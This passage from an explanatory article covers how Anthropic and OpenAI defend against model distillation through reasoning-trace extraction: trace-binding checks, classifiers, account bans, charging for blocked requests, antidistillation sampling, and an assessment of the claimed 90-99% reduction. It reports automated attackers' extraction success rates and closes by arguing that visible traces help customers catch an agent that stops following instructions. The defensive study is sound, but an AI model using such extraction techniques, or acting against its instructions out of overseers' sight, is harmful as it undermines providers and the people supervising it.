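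The repairs restrict where a trace can be reused. According to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether an encrypted trace comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the trace removed and the request processed without it. On several newer models, only the account that created a trace, or one linked to it, can use it. This makes it harder for distillers to continue with a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

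Anthropic first applied the stricter check to API accounts created since 31 August, where it saw the most abuse, and later to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Similarly, if someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

OpenAI also trained its newer models to resist extraction and added classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for signs of an attack. It then tested these defenses using automated attackers that were built on six models and adapted their attempts to the system's responses.

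| What the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The table gives average success rates from OpenAI's own test, which used automated attackers. Human attackers with time and money may find methods that the automated ones did not. The earlier safeguards, in the first column, worked poorly, since the attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request more than half the time.

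### Classifiers, bans and bills

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and other tools to detect coordination between accounts. Each prompt may be harmless on its own. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a request for data analysis with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any analyst might send this, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

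Bans have to be fast to be useful, because new accounts soon replace the banned ones. Just Security describes replacements that appeared within hours. Anthropic said in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the types it found fraudsters exploited most often.

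Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its classifiers block. When blocked requests are free, an attacker can try as many variations as the account allows and pay only for those that work. Suppose a request costs two cents and one in 500 gets through. Each trace then costs the attacker two cents if blocked requests are free, but $10 on average if they are charged at the full price. The charge therefore works best alongside a classifier that stops most attempts.

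### Changing the text itself

The agencies' advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, much as researchers had proposed altering the scores that classifiers return. Altering text has an advantage over altering scores because a language model can word a correct answer in many ways, while a classifier has only one right label. A provider can therefore choose wording that is bad for training without making the answer wrong.

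Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider uses a smaller model as a stand-in for the attacker's copy. For each possible next token, it estimates how much the copy's performance on some set of tasks would suffer if the copy trained on that token. It then samples from probabilities proportional to

p(y)^(1/τ) × exp(λ Δ(y))

Here p(y) is the target's probability for token y, τ is the sampling temperature, Δ(y) is the estimated harm to the copy, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ = 0, the model samples tokens as usual.

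Calculating Δ directly would mean training the stand-in separately on every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by calculating once how the stand-in's weights would have to change to make it worse at the tasks. They make a second version of the stand-in, shifted slightly in that direction, and compare the two versions' probabilities:

Δ(y) ≈ [ln q′(y) − ln q(y)] / ε

Here q is the original stand-in, q′ is the shifted one and ε is the size of the shift. A token that is more likely under q′, the worse version, would push a copy toward being worse. The provider has to run both versions of the stand-in for every token it generates, which adds computation to each answer.

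Suppose the target gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and their values of Δ are −1, 1 and 0. With a temperature of 1 and λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.28, 0.68 and 0.05. The second token was almost as good as the first, so choosing it more often does little harm to the answer. An unsuitable token such as the third would stay unlikely unless λ or its Δ were very large.

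In tests on mathematics problems, Savani and colleagues made traces much less useful for training a student while preserving more of the target's accuracy. A stronger setting further reduces both the traces' usefulness and the target's accuracy. The method also assumes that what harms the stand-in will harm the attacker's copy, though the student in their tests was a different model from the stand-in.

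A provider can limit the harm to honest customers by altering only its answers to suspicious requests, but that depends on the classifier being right. A customer it flags by mistake would pay for deliberately worse text, which is harder to notice and correct than an error message. The agencies report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect in order to detect such countermeasures, so distillers may notice sooner than honest customers.

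### The 90 to 99% claim and its price

On 12 October, Anthropic said distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens because of its new measures. It compared its classifier's robustness with that of the safeguards that keep Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and said the classifier's false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

The figures come from Anthropic, and no independent auditor has confirmed them. As KultureGeek notes, they count reasoning tokens taken from Anthropic's platform, so they don't show whether distillers gave up or moved to another provider. They also can't include extraction that Anthropic failed to notice. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company doesn't know how long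 the protection will last against new techniques.

Even a large reduction may leave enough reasoning text to improve another model in one area. A campaign that once collected a billion reasoning tokens would now get between 10 million and 100 million. At 5,000 tokens per trace, that is 2,000 to 20,000 traces, which is more than Muennighoff and colleagues used but too few to reproduce all of Claude's abilities. The measure also doesn't cover final answers and tool use, which customers have to see and which OpenAI's second student learned from.

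Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, but blocking also affects honest customers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a company that sends a million legitimate requests would have 1,000 of them blocked and might still be charged for some.

Developers also had to change programs that rewrote earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long history or changing the available tools. Anthropic offers other ways to do both. Its stopgap is to remove the affected traces. This keeps a program running, but the model no longer has access to its earlier reasoning and may generate many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

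O'Shei, a blogger who writes about the OpenAI measures, objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for those tokens and need to see them to follow what an autonomous agent is doing. A reasoning trace isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a customer who sees it can intervene before the agent does something destructive. A provider can watch the hidden traces on its customers' behalf, but it may not know what a particular customer told the agent to avoid.
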